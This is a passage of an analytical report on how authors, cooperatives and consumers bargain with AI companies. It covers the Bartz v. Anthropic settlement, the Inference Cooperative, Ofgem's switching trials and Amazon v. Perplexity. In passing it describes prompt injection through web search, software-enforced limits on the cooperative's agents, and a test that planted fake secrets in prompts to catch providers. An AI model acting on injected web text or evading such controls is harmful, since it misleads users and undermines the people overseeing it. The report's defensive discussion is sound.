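To negotiate terms like these, a union needs to understand how the employer's software works. Unions in the survey wanted a right to advice from outside data experts, and Euronews (2025) reports that they cannot afford to hire such experts themselves.

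## The authors' class action against Anthropic

Unions often struggle to find out how an employer's software works, but a plaintiff can get a court to order a company to hand over its records. The authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, in August 2024. Their lawyers obtained more than two million pages of documents, and Anthropic disclosed during the case that it had copied books from two pirate libraries. *Bartz v. Anthropic* ended in a $1.5 billion settlement for the copyright owners of 482,460 books. Unlike the Hollywood unions, the lawyers bargained directly with an AI developer, mostly for people who had never hired them.

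### How class counsel becomes a fiduciary

In an ordinary lawsuit, the client chooses the lawyer, can fire them and decides whether to settle. In a class action, a judge decides whether a few people may sue on behalf of everyone else. Judge William Alsup allowed this in July 2025, naming Graeber and companies belonging to Bartz and Johnson as class representatives and the law firms Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser as class counsel. From then on, the firms had to act in the interest of the whole class, and they could agree to a settlement that would bind every member who did not opt out in time.

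Class members can't easily supervise lawyers they did not choose, so a judge does some of the supervising. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23, a class settlement binds nobody until a judge finds it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge considers whether the representatives and counsel served the class adequately and negotiated at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate, and whether the deal treats members equitably. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) also requires a deal to be free of collusion and consistent with the plaintiffs' "fiduciary obligations to the Class". This check is much stricter than the one unions face under the duty of fair representation.

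There was good evidence that the three authors and their lawyers represented the class adequately. The authors gave sworn testimony, travelled to hearings, took part in the negotiations and edited the notice to members. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) describes 20 depositions, 17 disputes over evidence and two rounds of mediation. The first round failed, and a retired federal judge led the second. This is the lawyers' own account, but the court accepted most of it.

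Once both sides have signed a settlement, neither has much reason to tell the judge what is wrong with it. Alsup therefore postponed his approval after the first hearing and sent the parties 34 questions, which they answered in 53 pages. But even a careful judge can't know what Anthropic would have paid if counsel had held out for another month.

### The claim over pirated copies

In June 2025 Alsup ruled that Anthropic had made fair use of the books it bought when it scanned them and trained its models on them, so it needed no permission and owed no licence fee. He did not extend this to the books it had downloaded from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, which left the authors with a claim about how it had obtained them.

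That claim put them in a much stronger position than people who sell training data, because a developer can replace one voice recording with another but can't undo a past infringement by finding a new supplier. Copyright law also lets courts award statutory damages without proof of what the owner lost. These normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,460 books, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion.

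Without a deal, Anthropic faced a trial in December 2025 with those sums at stake. A trial was risky for the authors too. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review Alsup's decision to certify the class, and if it had won, each author might have had to sue alone. A jury could also have sided with Anthropic, and courts have questioned whether very large totals of statutory damages are constitutional.

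The settlement is about $3,109 per listed book before costs, which is four times the usual minimum and about 2% of the maximum. It is better to compare it with what a trial would have brought on average than with the maximum, as many objectors did. If the class had a 50% chance of winning, a trial would have been worth more than the settlement only if the jury awarded over $6,200 per book, or about $3 billion in total. A jury might have done that, but the appeals would have taken years, and no court had previously recognised such a claim against an AI company on a full record of evidence. The settlement therefore looks like a good result for the claims it covers.

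### What the members received

Anthropic agreed to pay the $1.5 billion in four instalments and cannot get any of it back, even if some owners never claim. This avoided a dispute over unclaimed money like the one that followed the Mastercard settlement. Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies. It said it had not used the files to train any language model it released commercially.

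In return, members gave up their claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over what Claude produces and the company's future conduct, so the agreement gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

By mid-April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. The court approved the settlement in July, which made it possible to estimate the payment for each book.

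| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for running the settlement | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three class representatives | −$45,000 |
| Left for members | $1,377,538,692 |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed works | $3,127 per work |

The novelist Courtney Milan made this calculation, which appears in *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals. It leaves out interest on the fund, and members would get slightly more if running the settlement costs less than the amount reserved for it. An author would receive the full $3,127 for a book if they hold all the rights, or about $1,564 if they split the payment equally with a publisher.

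The payment per book also depended on how many other owners claimed. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that the payment would have been about $4,876 per book if claims had stopped at the 54% that counsel reported in March. The Guild had urged authors to claim, which helped those it reached but reduced the payment to everyone who had already claimed.

### How the judge set the lawyers' fees

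Class counsel are paid only if they win, and their fee comes out of the members' money. They had agreed to ask for no more than 25% of the fund, or $375 million. They first requested $300 million and later reduced this to $187.5 million. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, awarded $101.6 million in the final decision.

Judges in that region often start from 25% of the fund, but the appeals court has warned that this can give lawyers a windfall when a settlement is very large. Martínez-Olguín therefore started from the lawyers' time. She accepted 34,381.6 hours at rates from $550 to $2,250, which came to $27,082,963, and multiplied that by 3.75. The $187.5 million request would have required a multiplier of 6.92, and the region's usual range is 1 to 4. As a check, she noted that her award was just under 6.8% of the fund. It left members about $195 more per claimed book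 than the request would have.

The multiplier rewards counsel for the quality of their work, the result, and the risk of never being paid. A firm that expected to win only 27% of such cases would need a multiplier of about 3.75 to earn its normal rates on average. That seems a reasonable allowance for risk in a lawsuit that began in 2024 with an untested claim.

The multiplier is harder to justify for the 11,891 hours that the firms expected to work between December 2025 and February 2027. Anthropic had already signed the deal by then, and Alsup had given it preliminary approval, so the firms faced much less risk of earning nothing. If those hours are billed at the average rate of $788, they account for about $35 million of the award after the multiplier. But the judge now handling the case is withholding 10% of the fee until counsel report how the money was distributed, and she can reduce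 the fee if they worked fewer hours than they predicted.

Each way of paying lawyers creates its own conflict of interest. Suppose counsel could spend another $10 million worth of time on a trial that would probably add nothing to the settlement. Under a 12.5% commission they would probably earn nothing extra, so they would settle. Under the judge's formula they could earn another $37.5 million, so they might prefer to keep going. But a commission can make lawyers settle too early. A trial with an even chance of $4 billion or nothing would be worth $2 billion on average. An author with one book might take that gamble, but two firms that had worked unpaid for a year might prefer a certain $187.5 million from settling.

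Nothing in the court's order suggests that counsel accepted too little for the class, and some of the settlement's terms made that less likely. Defendants sometimes promise not to oppose the lawyers' fees, which can induce the lawyers to accept a low settlement, but Anthropic made no such promise. Counsel also committed to taking their fee only as class members receive their money, which gives them a reason to get the claims paid.

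The judge was also strict with the class representatives, awarding them $15,000 each instead of the $50,000 they had requested, although she praised their work and no objector had challenged the request. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* points out that $15,000 equals about five hours of the lawyers' time at the rate she allowed them, roughly $2,950 an hour. Large awards could tempt representatives to endorse a poor deal, but small ones may discourage authors from volunteering for two years of work.

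Alsup had also worried about what he called "add-on" law firms. Class counsel had brought in other firms, including two that would represent the publishers in the class. He said that only the firms he had appointed could be paid from the settlement, and Martínez-Olguín followed that rule. She also refused to reimburse $340,000 that outside firms had spent on the case. These rulings stopped more lawyers from collecting fees out of the members' money, but they mean that members who need a lawyer in a dispute with other members must pay for one themselves.

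### Authors against publishers

Such arguments were likely because the class included both authors and their publishers. A publisher usually holds the legal right to copy a book, while the author has a right to royalties. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* explains that the two are separate members of the class and should each submit a claim. Both stood to gain from a larger settlement, but once the total was fixed, each could gain only at the other's expense. Class counsel owed a duty to both and could not take either side.

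Class counsel consulted authors and publishers, then drew up a plan that splits the money for most books equally between the two unless someone claims a different share. Counsel describe equal shares as the norm in trade and university publishing contracts. Publishers with long lists of titles gain the most. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles in the settlement, so half of an estimated $3,000 for each would bring it about $21 million.

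Many authors resented splitting the payment equally with their publishers, since they had written the books. The publishers could reply that they owned the rights Anthropic had infringed, and that an equal share is more than most authors earn in royalties on a sale. An author who has regained the rights is entitled to the whole payment, but the Authors Guild reports that some authors who believed they had regained theirs found that their publisher had claimed half.

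Textbook authors are in a worse position because the plan sets no default for them. Counsel found too little agreement among educational contracts to choose one, so each claimant has to state the share they believe is right. Kim Pawlak, who runs an association of about 4,000 textbook and academic authors, told the court in a letter that many publishers were claiming 85% to 95%, and that educational authors made up about a quarter of the class (Albanese, 2026, *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*).

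Suppose a publisher claims 90% of the $3,127 for a textbook and the author thinks she deserves half. The difference is $1,251, but four hours with a lawyer at $400 an hour would cost her $1,600. The publisher may have the same dispute over 1,000 textbooks, with $1.25 million at stake, so it can afford to have a lawyer prepare one argument for all of them. The author faces the original problem of dealing with a company alone, although the company is now a member of the same class.

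Pawlak heard mainly from authors with complaints, and some contracts may well entitle publishers to 90%. But even an author with a strong case has little reason to pursue it. If the two sides can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and nobody can appeal. Two objectors argued that the special master would favour publishers or that the process should have included authors' agents. The judge replied that she had checked his credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts. Her checks answer the charge of bias, but they don't help an author who can't work out what to argue. The court could have set aside $1 million for lawyers to advise textbook authors, which would have cost other members about $2.27 per claimed book.

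### The books left off the list

Many authors received nothing because no one had registered their books in time. The class included only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

These conditions made the case easier to win. Courts presume that a copyright is valid if the owner registered it within five years of publication, so counsel did not have to prove ownership book by book. Owners also generally need timely registration to claim statutory damages, and those damages gave the class most of its bargaining power. If counsel had included every book in the two libraries, Alsup might have refused to certify the class, or Anthropic might have offered much less per book.

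Authors often rely on their publishers to register their books, so some of them lost $1,500 or more because of someone else's mistake. Several Italian publishers also objected to the limits of the class. The judge replied that owners of books that were not on the list had given up nothing and could still sue. This is true, but without statutory damages these owners would have to prove what the infringement cost them or earned Anthropic. The right to sue is worth very little if the provable loss is one $15 sale.

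In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to pay authors whose books they had failed to register, and to give up their claims on books that had long been out of print. The settlement doesn't require publishers to do either, so they can ignore the request.

Another dispute concerned books that authors had registered as a group. The list identifies each work by its registration number, so an author who registered five books under one number might be able to claim only about $3,127 instead of $15,636. Victoria Pinder objected to this but did not persuade the judge. In the *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), class counsel replied that any author can register a book individually. Authors can do that for future books, but the advice came too late for books that Anthropic had already downloaded.

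Counsel also argued that the list was nearly complete. The price covered up to 500,000 works, so Anthropic could have added more than 17,000 at no extra cost and protected itself from lawsuits over them, but it did not. This suggests that few works were missing by the list's method of counting, though it doesn't show that the method was fair to authors with group registrations.

### Objections and opt-outs

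Counsel told the court that members had "voted overwhelmingly" to accept the deal. That overstates what filing a claim shows, because a member who disliked the settlement but missed the opt-out deadline was still bound by it and could only claim the money or get nothing.

The 91.3% is also a share of works, not people. One publisher can claim thousands of books, and a book counts as claimed even if its author has never heard of the case. By 19 March, members had filed 99,450 claims for 264,809 works. Claims for another 175,681 works arrived over the next four weeks. Counsel had said some of the largest members were still expected to claim, so big publishers probably account for much of that increase. The rate is still high, since by some estimates fewer than 10% of members claim in a typical class action.

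The judge overruled every objection. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, counted 53 objections, while the court counted 54 objections or comments, a few of them supportive. Objectors complained about the settlement amount, the fees, the limits of the class and the notice to members. The administrator had sent the notice directly to 594,945 possible members, and 506,194 of those notices did not come back as undeliverable.

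Owners of 1,802 works, about 0.37% of the list, opted out in 350 valid requests. The low number is some evidence that members approved of the settlement, particularly because outside firms had campaigned for them to opt out, but people who never read the notice also stay in by default. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel learned of the settlement one day after the deadline and then had a stroke. She said she could not understand the English notice. The judge let her and her nephew Jordi Castells, a co-author, opt out late, but refused the other late requests, including one from an entertainment lawyer who had received at least one notice.

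Opting out of the settlement is risky. Suppose an author would get $1,564 by staying in. If she sues instead, has a 50% chance of winning and pays her lawyer a third of what she wins, her share of the award before the fee must be more than about $4,700 for her to do better on average. An award near the $750 minimum would leave her with less than the settlement, but she could get much more if a jury finds that Anthropic infringed wilfully. About 100 authors and publishers, including Esquivel and Castells, opted out and are suing in a group of joined lawsuits. If they win large awards, class members who stayed in may regret it but can't reopen the settlement.

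### Appeals and payments

Lawyers left out of the fee award were the first to appeal. The firms representing publishers filed on 19 August 2026, and another firm followed the next day. That firm said it did not want to change the total fee, so it was presumably seeking part of class counsel's share.

On 31 August a class member whose objection had failed filed a third appeal, which could have delayed everyone's payments. She challenged the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. The court told her to file again in the proper form. It is unclear whether any of the three appeals has been decided, but none of them stopped the first payments.

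According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the first instalment is $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total, with payments starting in the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that money had reached authors by 28 November. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit of $450 million plus interest, which is due around 19 December because the company listed its shares in November. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World estimates in *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) that this deposit will add about $930 per work.

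The first round included only books whose owners agreed on their shares. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, disputed works must wait for a later one. Delay puts pressure on both sides to compromise, but an author who needs $300 this month will feel that pressure more than a publisher with a legal department.

### No say over future books

The settlement gives authors no continuing influence over how Anthropic uses books. It doesn't require the company to tell them which books it trains on, meet them or pay for new uses, as a continuing licence might. Some objectors asked for a licensing scheme, for Claude to credit its sources, for AI models to be deleted or for training on scanned books to end. The judge replied that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

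There was also a good reason not to include a licence for future training. In 2011 a court rejected a settlement between authors and Google over scanned books, partly because it would have released claims over future conduct. A training licence would have raised a similar problem, because counsel would have been selling the future rights of people who had never hired them and might not have read the notice.

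But the rights that authors kept may not be worth much. If buying and scanning each of the 482,460 books cost $20, Anthropic could replace them all for less than $10 million, under 1% of what it paid to settle. Under Alsup's ruling it could then train on those copies without a licence, and authors would receive at most their usual royalty on one sale of each book. Other judges may disagree with Alsup, and authors can still sue over what Claude writes. The settlement therefore strongly discourages developers from downloading pirated books but gives them little reason to negotiate with authors about training.

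*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors consider the payment small next to the continuing threat from AI. They may have preferred less money and some control over training, like the 40 people who preferred Offer B. The class never voted on such a choice. Its members could take the money, object or leave. Those who want a say over the next models will need a representative that still exists after the money is paid out.

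## Cooperatives and group schemes that buy services for their members

A cooperative that buys AI services can represent its members for as long as they remain customers, whereas a class action ends once the money is paid. In group buying, an intermediary offers a supplier the business of many customers in return for a lower price or better terms. Much as a union threatens to stop its members' work, a group buyer threatens to take its members' money elsewhere, but that threat is weak if the group is small.

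### The Inference Cooperative

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer a query. Training a large model takes an enormous upfront investment, whereas the cost of inference depends mostly on usage. Nathan Schneider, a professor in Colorado, explains in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026) that this makes inference suitable for a cooperative, which can start without much capital. He registered the Inference Cooperative's web address in late September 2026 and had a basic chat service running within a day or two. The cooperative buys inference from companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and doesn't train models itself.

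Members of the Inference Cooperative choose how much to pay, starting at $5 a month, and many pay $15. Whatever they pay, each member gets a $15 monthly credit and a vote. Members can spend the credit in the chat or through their own software, and can buy more when it runs out. They can choose a model for its privacy, its use of renewable energy, or because it was developed as a public good.

The first charter gave Schneider all the power but required a new one at 50 members. The cooperative reached that number in about a month, and members then agreed to a charter that lets them adopt binding policies and fire Schneider as general manager. On 25 November they approved a working group on computing infrastructure, according to the Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*. The group can propose new infrastructure, but members must approve any change.

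The members had not decided whether the chat should search the web by default. jbwexler (2026) argued in *Decide whether web search should be on by default* that most users would expect it to. Another member worried about prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks a model into misbehaving, and suggested leaving search off unless a member turns it on. That seems a sensible compromise, since members don't all need the same setting. A third member noticed that search was on in a configuration file but appeared as off in the chat, so the members also had to work out which setting they already had.

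AI agents do much of the daily work at the Inference Cooperative. Its *Agentic systems* describes one, Inferencebot, that monitors the service, handles memberships and makes backups. Inferencebot takes instructions only from the general manager and one other named account. Three other agents can each spend at most $5 every 30 days, and separate software enforces the limit, so an agent cannot ignore it. These controls limit the damage a faulty agent can do, but members still depend on very few people between votes.

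The cooperative is also not a separate legal entity, because it operates under Metagov, a non-profit research network that Schneider helps to lead. Members' power to dismiss him therefore comes from the charter and probably depends on Metagov respecting it.

### Choosing a supplier and changing its terms

So far the cooperative has mainly helped members choose among suppliers. Schneider had tried several on his own. Some offered renewable energy and others privacy, but none offered everything he wanted. The cooperative now brings such suppliers together in one service, so members don't each have to search for them.

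The cooperative has not necessarily obtained better terms from its suppliers. One of them, GreenPT, offers all its customers renewable power, European hosting and a promise not to train models on their conversations, so members could get these terms by going to GreenPT directly. A discount, longer notice before a model is withdrawn or a right to inspect how GreenPT deletes data would improve on those terms, but there is no public sign yet that the cooperative has won anything like this from a supplier.

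The cooperative's small size makes it difficult to negotiate a discount. If 50 members each use their full $15 credit, the cooperative spends $750 a month, or $9,000 a year, divided among its suppliers. A supplier that refused a 10% discount would risk losing at most $9,000 a year to save $900. It might agree in the hope that the cooperative will grow, but losing the cooperative would hardly affect it.

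The cooperative has a good alternative to any one provider, because several companies can run the same open-weight models. But it has no influence over how developers make those models. Schneider admits that the models are "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy" and hopes to raise standards as the cooperative's purchasing power grows.

A much larger intermediary can put pressure on suppliers. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' queries to many AI providers, handles about 25 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a day. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter disconnected three providers after the test. Losing access to OpenRouter's customers could cost a provider far more than losing the cooperative, although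 those customers can't vote on which providers OpenRouter disconnects.

Small buyers can sometimes check a supplier's promises without any bargaining power. In private inference, a user's prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine, and only the code on that machine can read it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the code, which an auditor can compare with the published version. This helps a cooperative that could never persuade a supplier to accept an inspection. Private inference isn't a complete guarantee, since the providers that OpenRouter apparently disconnected include Phala, which runs only private inference.

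The cooperative could also buy its own computers, which is one of the working group's aims. It would then depend less on suppliers but need the upfront capital it has so far avoided. A $30,000 server, for example, would cost more than three years of credits for all 50 members. An experiment called co/core tries to avoid this cost by running models on participants' idle computers, but its makers at Graze warn against trusting it with confidential work.

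Institutions have more money to bargain with. Schneider has proposed a similar cooperative for American universities, and discussions continue. By his account, his own university signed a large contract for ChatGPT with almost no consultation, which shows the risk of leaving the decision to an institution.

### Ofgem's collective switching trials

The Inference Cooperative is too new to show how well group buying works. Much better evidence comes from household energy in Great Britain, where the regulator, Ofgem, tested a scheme in which an intermediary negotiated a special tariff and offered it to customers. Ofgem (2019) reports on five randomised trials with customers of three energy suppliers.

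The customers had been on a default tariff for more than three years. The Competition and Markets Authority had found in 2016 that many customers on such tariffs paid substantially more than people who switched regularly. Ofgem randomly assigned customers to receive letters about the special tariff or to a control group that received no letters. Some trials also had a group that received letters without a special tariff. According to summary slides from Ofgem (2019), the trials excluded some customers to simplify delivery, including those with prepayment meters and those who received the warm home discount, a rebate mainly for poorer households.

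Ofgem chose the price comparison service energyhelpline as the intermediary through a competitive process. Ofgem's *Active Choice Collective Switch* (2018) explains that energyhelpline negotiated the tariff, taking suppliers' service ratings into account, and calculated how much each customer could save. Customers received three letters: an introduction, a personal savings estimate and a reminder with a deadline. They could switch online or by phone by giving only their name and postcode, because their supplier had already passed on their tariff and energy use.

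In the first trial, 22.4% of customers who received letters switched, compared with 2.6% of the control group. Ofgem (2018) found that 26.9% of customers switched when all the letters carried their existing supplier's branding, but only 15.0% when they all carried Ofgem's. The second trial raised switching from 4% to 24%. The third, held after the government had capped default tariffs, still raised it from 4.5% to 30%, with an average saving of £263, according to Ofgem's *Record numbers of people save money after taking part*.

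These are very large effects for three letters. The average saving in the first trial was £298 a year. If the extra switchers saved that much, the scheme saved an average of about £59 a year for every customer who received letters, including those who ignored them. Ofgem's *Eight times as many people get a better deal* reports that almost a quarter of those who switched through energyhelpline were over 75. Most switchers preferred to use the phone, so an online-only scheme would probably have missed many of them.

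However, the trials are weaker evidence that the group's bargaining power lowered the price. The BBC's *Energy switch trial brings savings* reports that only about half of those who switched in the first trial took the special tariff, which saved them £261 on average. The other half must have saved about £335 on average, since the average across all switchers was £298. Some of them may have saved more because they used more energy, and the special tariff also had to come from a supplier with decent service. Even so, the tariff energyhelpline negotiated was not the best deal for everyone.

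The special tariff still helped, because letters that left it out persuaded fewer people to switch. It may have worked mainly by giving people one simple offer and a deadline. Ofgem did not test whether energyhelpline could have obtained the same price without negotiating for a group.

How a comparison service is paid can create a conflict of interest. British services usually receive a commission from the supplier that gains the customer, and energyhelpline probably did here too. If so, it would earn as much from a switch that saved someone £20 as from one that saved £300, and might prefer suppliers that paid it more. Ofgem reduced this risk by requiring bidders to have a service rating of at least 2.5 stars. Customers also saw the special tariff alongside others on the market, so they could tell if energyhelpline had negotiated badly.

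The effect may have lasted. Utility Week reports that Ofgem followed about 49,000 customers from the first trial for 17 months. Of those who had switched during the trial, 63% switched again, while about 33% of the others switched. But people who switch once are probably more willing to switch anyway, so the letters may not explain the whole gap.

### How far the energy results apply to AI

Electricity is the same whichever company sells it, so energy customers can choose on price and service. AI models differ in the quality of their answers, and people who switch assistants may lose stored conversations. The closest equivalent to electricity is an open-weight model that several companies run. Commercial buying clubs already serve that market, so people who only want cheap inference may not need a cooperative. Command Code's *MOAT membership*, for example, advertises more than 100 open models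 at "wholesale prices" for $5 a month.

Ofgem, unlike any AI cooperative, could also require suppliers to take part in its trials and share the data needed to estimate each customer's savings. The most effective letters came from the customer's existing supplier. OpenAI is unlikely to recommend the Inference Cooperative to its subscribers, and no regulator can make it do so. The cooperative has to find members one at a time, and it can't estimate their savings unless they know how much AI they use.

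Prices may be the most important difference. The energy customers saved money because their default tariffs were expensive, but Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, describe AI subscriptions as heavily subsidised. Their firm had earlier calculated that a $200 Claude plan could cover $8,000 worth of use. A cooperative that pays for every query can't match that for heavy users. It can save money for someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant but uses only $3 worth, and who could join the cooperative for $5 instead. These light users most resemble Ofgem's customers, and they too may never check whether they are overpaying.

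### Who pays for the equal credits

Light users also matter to the cooperative's finances, because every member gets a $15 credit but the cooperative pays suppliers only for what members use. The table shows how much each of four imaginary members would add to or take from its funds in a month, before other costs.

| Member | Pays | Uses | Effect on the cooperative's funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user, low dues | $5 | $3 | +$2 |
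| Light user, high dues | $20 | $3 | +$17 |
| Heavy user, low dues | $5 | $15 | −$10 |
| Heavy user, high dues | $20 | $15 | +$5 |

The cooperative intends for members who can afford more to subsidise those who can't. But light users also subsidise heavy ones, whatever their incomes. A student who pays $5 and asks a few questions a week helps cover the usage of a high-earning programmer who also chose to pay $5 and uses the whole credit.

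Suppose 40 light users and 10 heavy users each pay $10 a month. The cooperative collects $500 and spends $270 on inference, which leaves $230 for everything else. If all 50 members used their full credits, for example by running AI agents, inference would cost $750 and the cooperative would lose $250 a month. It expects growing use to force it to change its prices, and says members will decide how.

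The subsidy can also go from heavy users to other members. If the cooperative added 10% to the price of extra credits, a heavy user who bought $100 worth would pay an additional $10, more than the $5 by which her monthly credit exceeded her dues.

Members could instead vote to cut the monthly credit from $15 to $8, which would save $70 a month, enough to reduce everyone's dues by $1.40. The 40 light users would each gain $1.40 and the 10 heavy users would each lose $5.60, so the cut would probably pass easily. Commercial subscribers can't vote on such changes. In November 2026 OpenAI made some customers reach their usage limits sooner at the same price, and its email announcing the change gave no figures, as Gupta (2026) reports in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*.

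The heavy users might then leave for a subsidised subscription. The cooperative would spend only $120 a month with suppliers, down from $270 before the cut, and would have even less to offer a supplier in return for a discount. It might keep both groups by giving every member a smaller equal credit, selling extra credits at cost, and setting up a fund for members who can't afford them, though someone would have to decide who qualifies for help.

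## The right to send an agent: Permission Slip, Amazon v. Perplexity and the AI AGENT Act

A group buyer such as the Inference Cooperative can deal only with suppliers willing to sell to it. Most companies have no legal duty to talk to a customer's representative, so they can ignore the representative's letters or block its software. California made an exception for privacy requests. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, residents can ask a company what data it holds on them, have it delete that data or tell it to stop selling it. They can also appoint an "authorized agent" to make these requests, and the company has to respond to that agent.

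### Permission Slip

In 2023 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit best known for testing products, launched Permission Slip, an app based on this rule. The app showed users what kinds of data a company collected. Users could tap a button to have Consumer Reports, acting as their agent, ask the company to stop selling their data or to delete it. Filling in forms for 40 companies, at ten minutes each, would take more than six hours, so the app made it practical to use rights that most people would otherwise ignore.

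Companies can still slow the process down. Before disclosing or deleting data, a company may ask the agent for the user's signed permission. It may also ask the user to prove her identity or confirm that she appointed the agent. Without these checks, an impostor could use an agent to steal someone's records. But if 40 companies each write to the user for confirmation, she ends up doing much of the work herself.

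The rules are looser for a request to stop selling data, since an impostor could do little harm by making one. The agent needs only the user's signed permission, and the company may not make the user confirm it. In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including demanding this confirmation. A right to send an agent therefore needs a regulator that will punish companies for adding extra steps.

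Permission Slip was free when it launched. Consumer Reports is funded mainly by subscriptions and donations and takes no advertising, so it had little reason to be lenient with the companies. California also forbids authorized agents to use people's data for anything except making the request, checking identity and preventing fraud. But a free service lasts only as long as its parent organisation or donors will pay for it.

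An authorized agent can't negotiate much, because the legislature has already set what each user is entitled to. A company that receives 10,000 deletion requests from Consumer Reports has to answer them all, but it doesn't have to discuss how much data it will collect next year.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

No comparable law requires a shop to admit a customer's agent. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer. When she asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

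Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon tried technical barriers and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

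The two companies disagreed about whose consent counts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 precedent that favored Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could shut out another company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity replied that people have a right to choose the software that represents them, and that companies may not discriminate against them for their choice.

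Amazon and Perplexity also disagreed about whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a person or a program is using an account, since a faulty program could place hundreds of mistaken orders. But a shop that doesn't want agents will turn away any that identify themselves, so it makes sense for Perplexity to identify its agent only if Amazon has to let it in.

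Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. In a court filing quoted by Courthouse News, Perplexity argued that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for advertisements and that nobody can persuade them to buy extras. Suppose a shopper needs batteries, and Amazon lists a sponsored pack at $14 above an equally good one at $10. A loyal agent buys the $10 pack, so the shopper saves $4 and the sponsor gets nothing for its money. Amazon therefore has a reason to exclude even perfectly safe agents, especially loyal ones, though its security concerns may still be valid.

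### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon in March 2026, though she found it a close question. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what users had permitted. She issued an injunction barring the assistant from the store, but the Ninth Circuit paused it eight days later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

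On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser contacts Amazon and Perplexity's servers only tell the assistant what to do with a page the browser has already loaded. The assistant itself could not have broken the law, because the law applies to people and companies and the court regarded the assistant as a tool.

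The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, customers who asked it to shop for them might be committing a crime by helping. ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* warned that Amazon's theory could also cover more ordinary software, such as price trackers, ad blockers and screen readers for people with low vision. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the ruling because big companies often use the anti-hacking law to threaten people who make such tools.

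However, the ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve anyone's agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that it is narrow. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments added to the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for those users. Amazon could perhaps close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. The ruling may have moved some of the legal risk from Perplexity to the users it represents.

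It also gives the least protection to agents that would suit a group. The court's reasoning depended on Comet running on each user's computer, and Wilson Sonsini advises other companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit. But a cooperative that wanted to watch prices day and night for 10,000 members would probably do it from its own servers, because members switch their laptops off. Amazon could then argue that the cooperative itself was accessing the store.

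Amazon asked the court to reconsider in August, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

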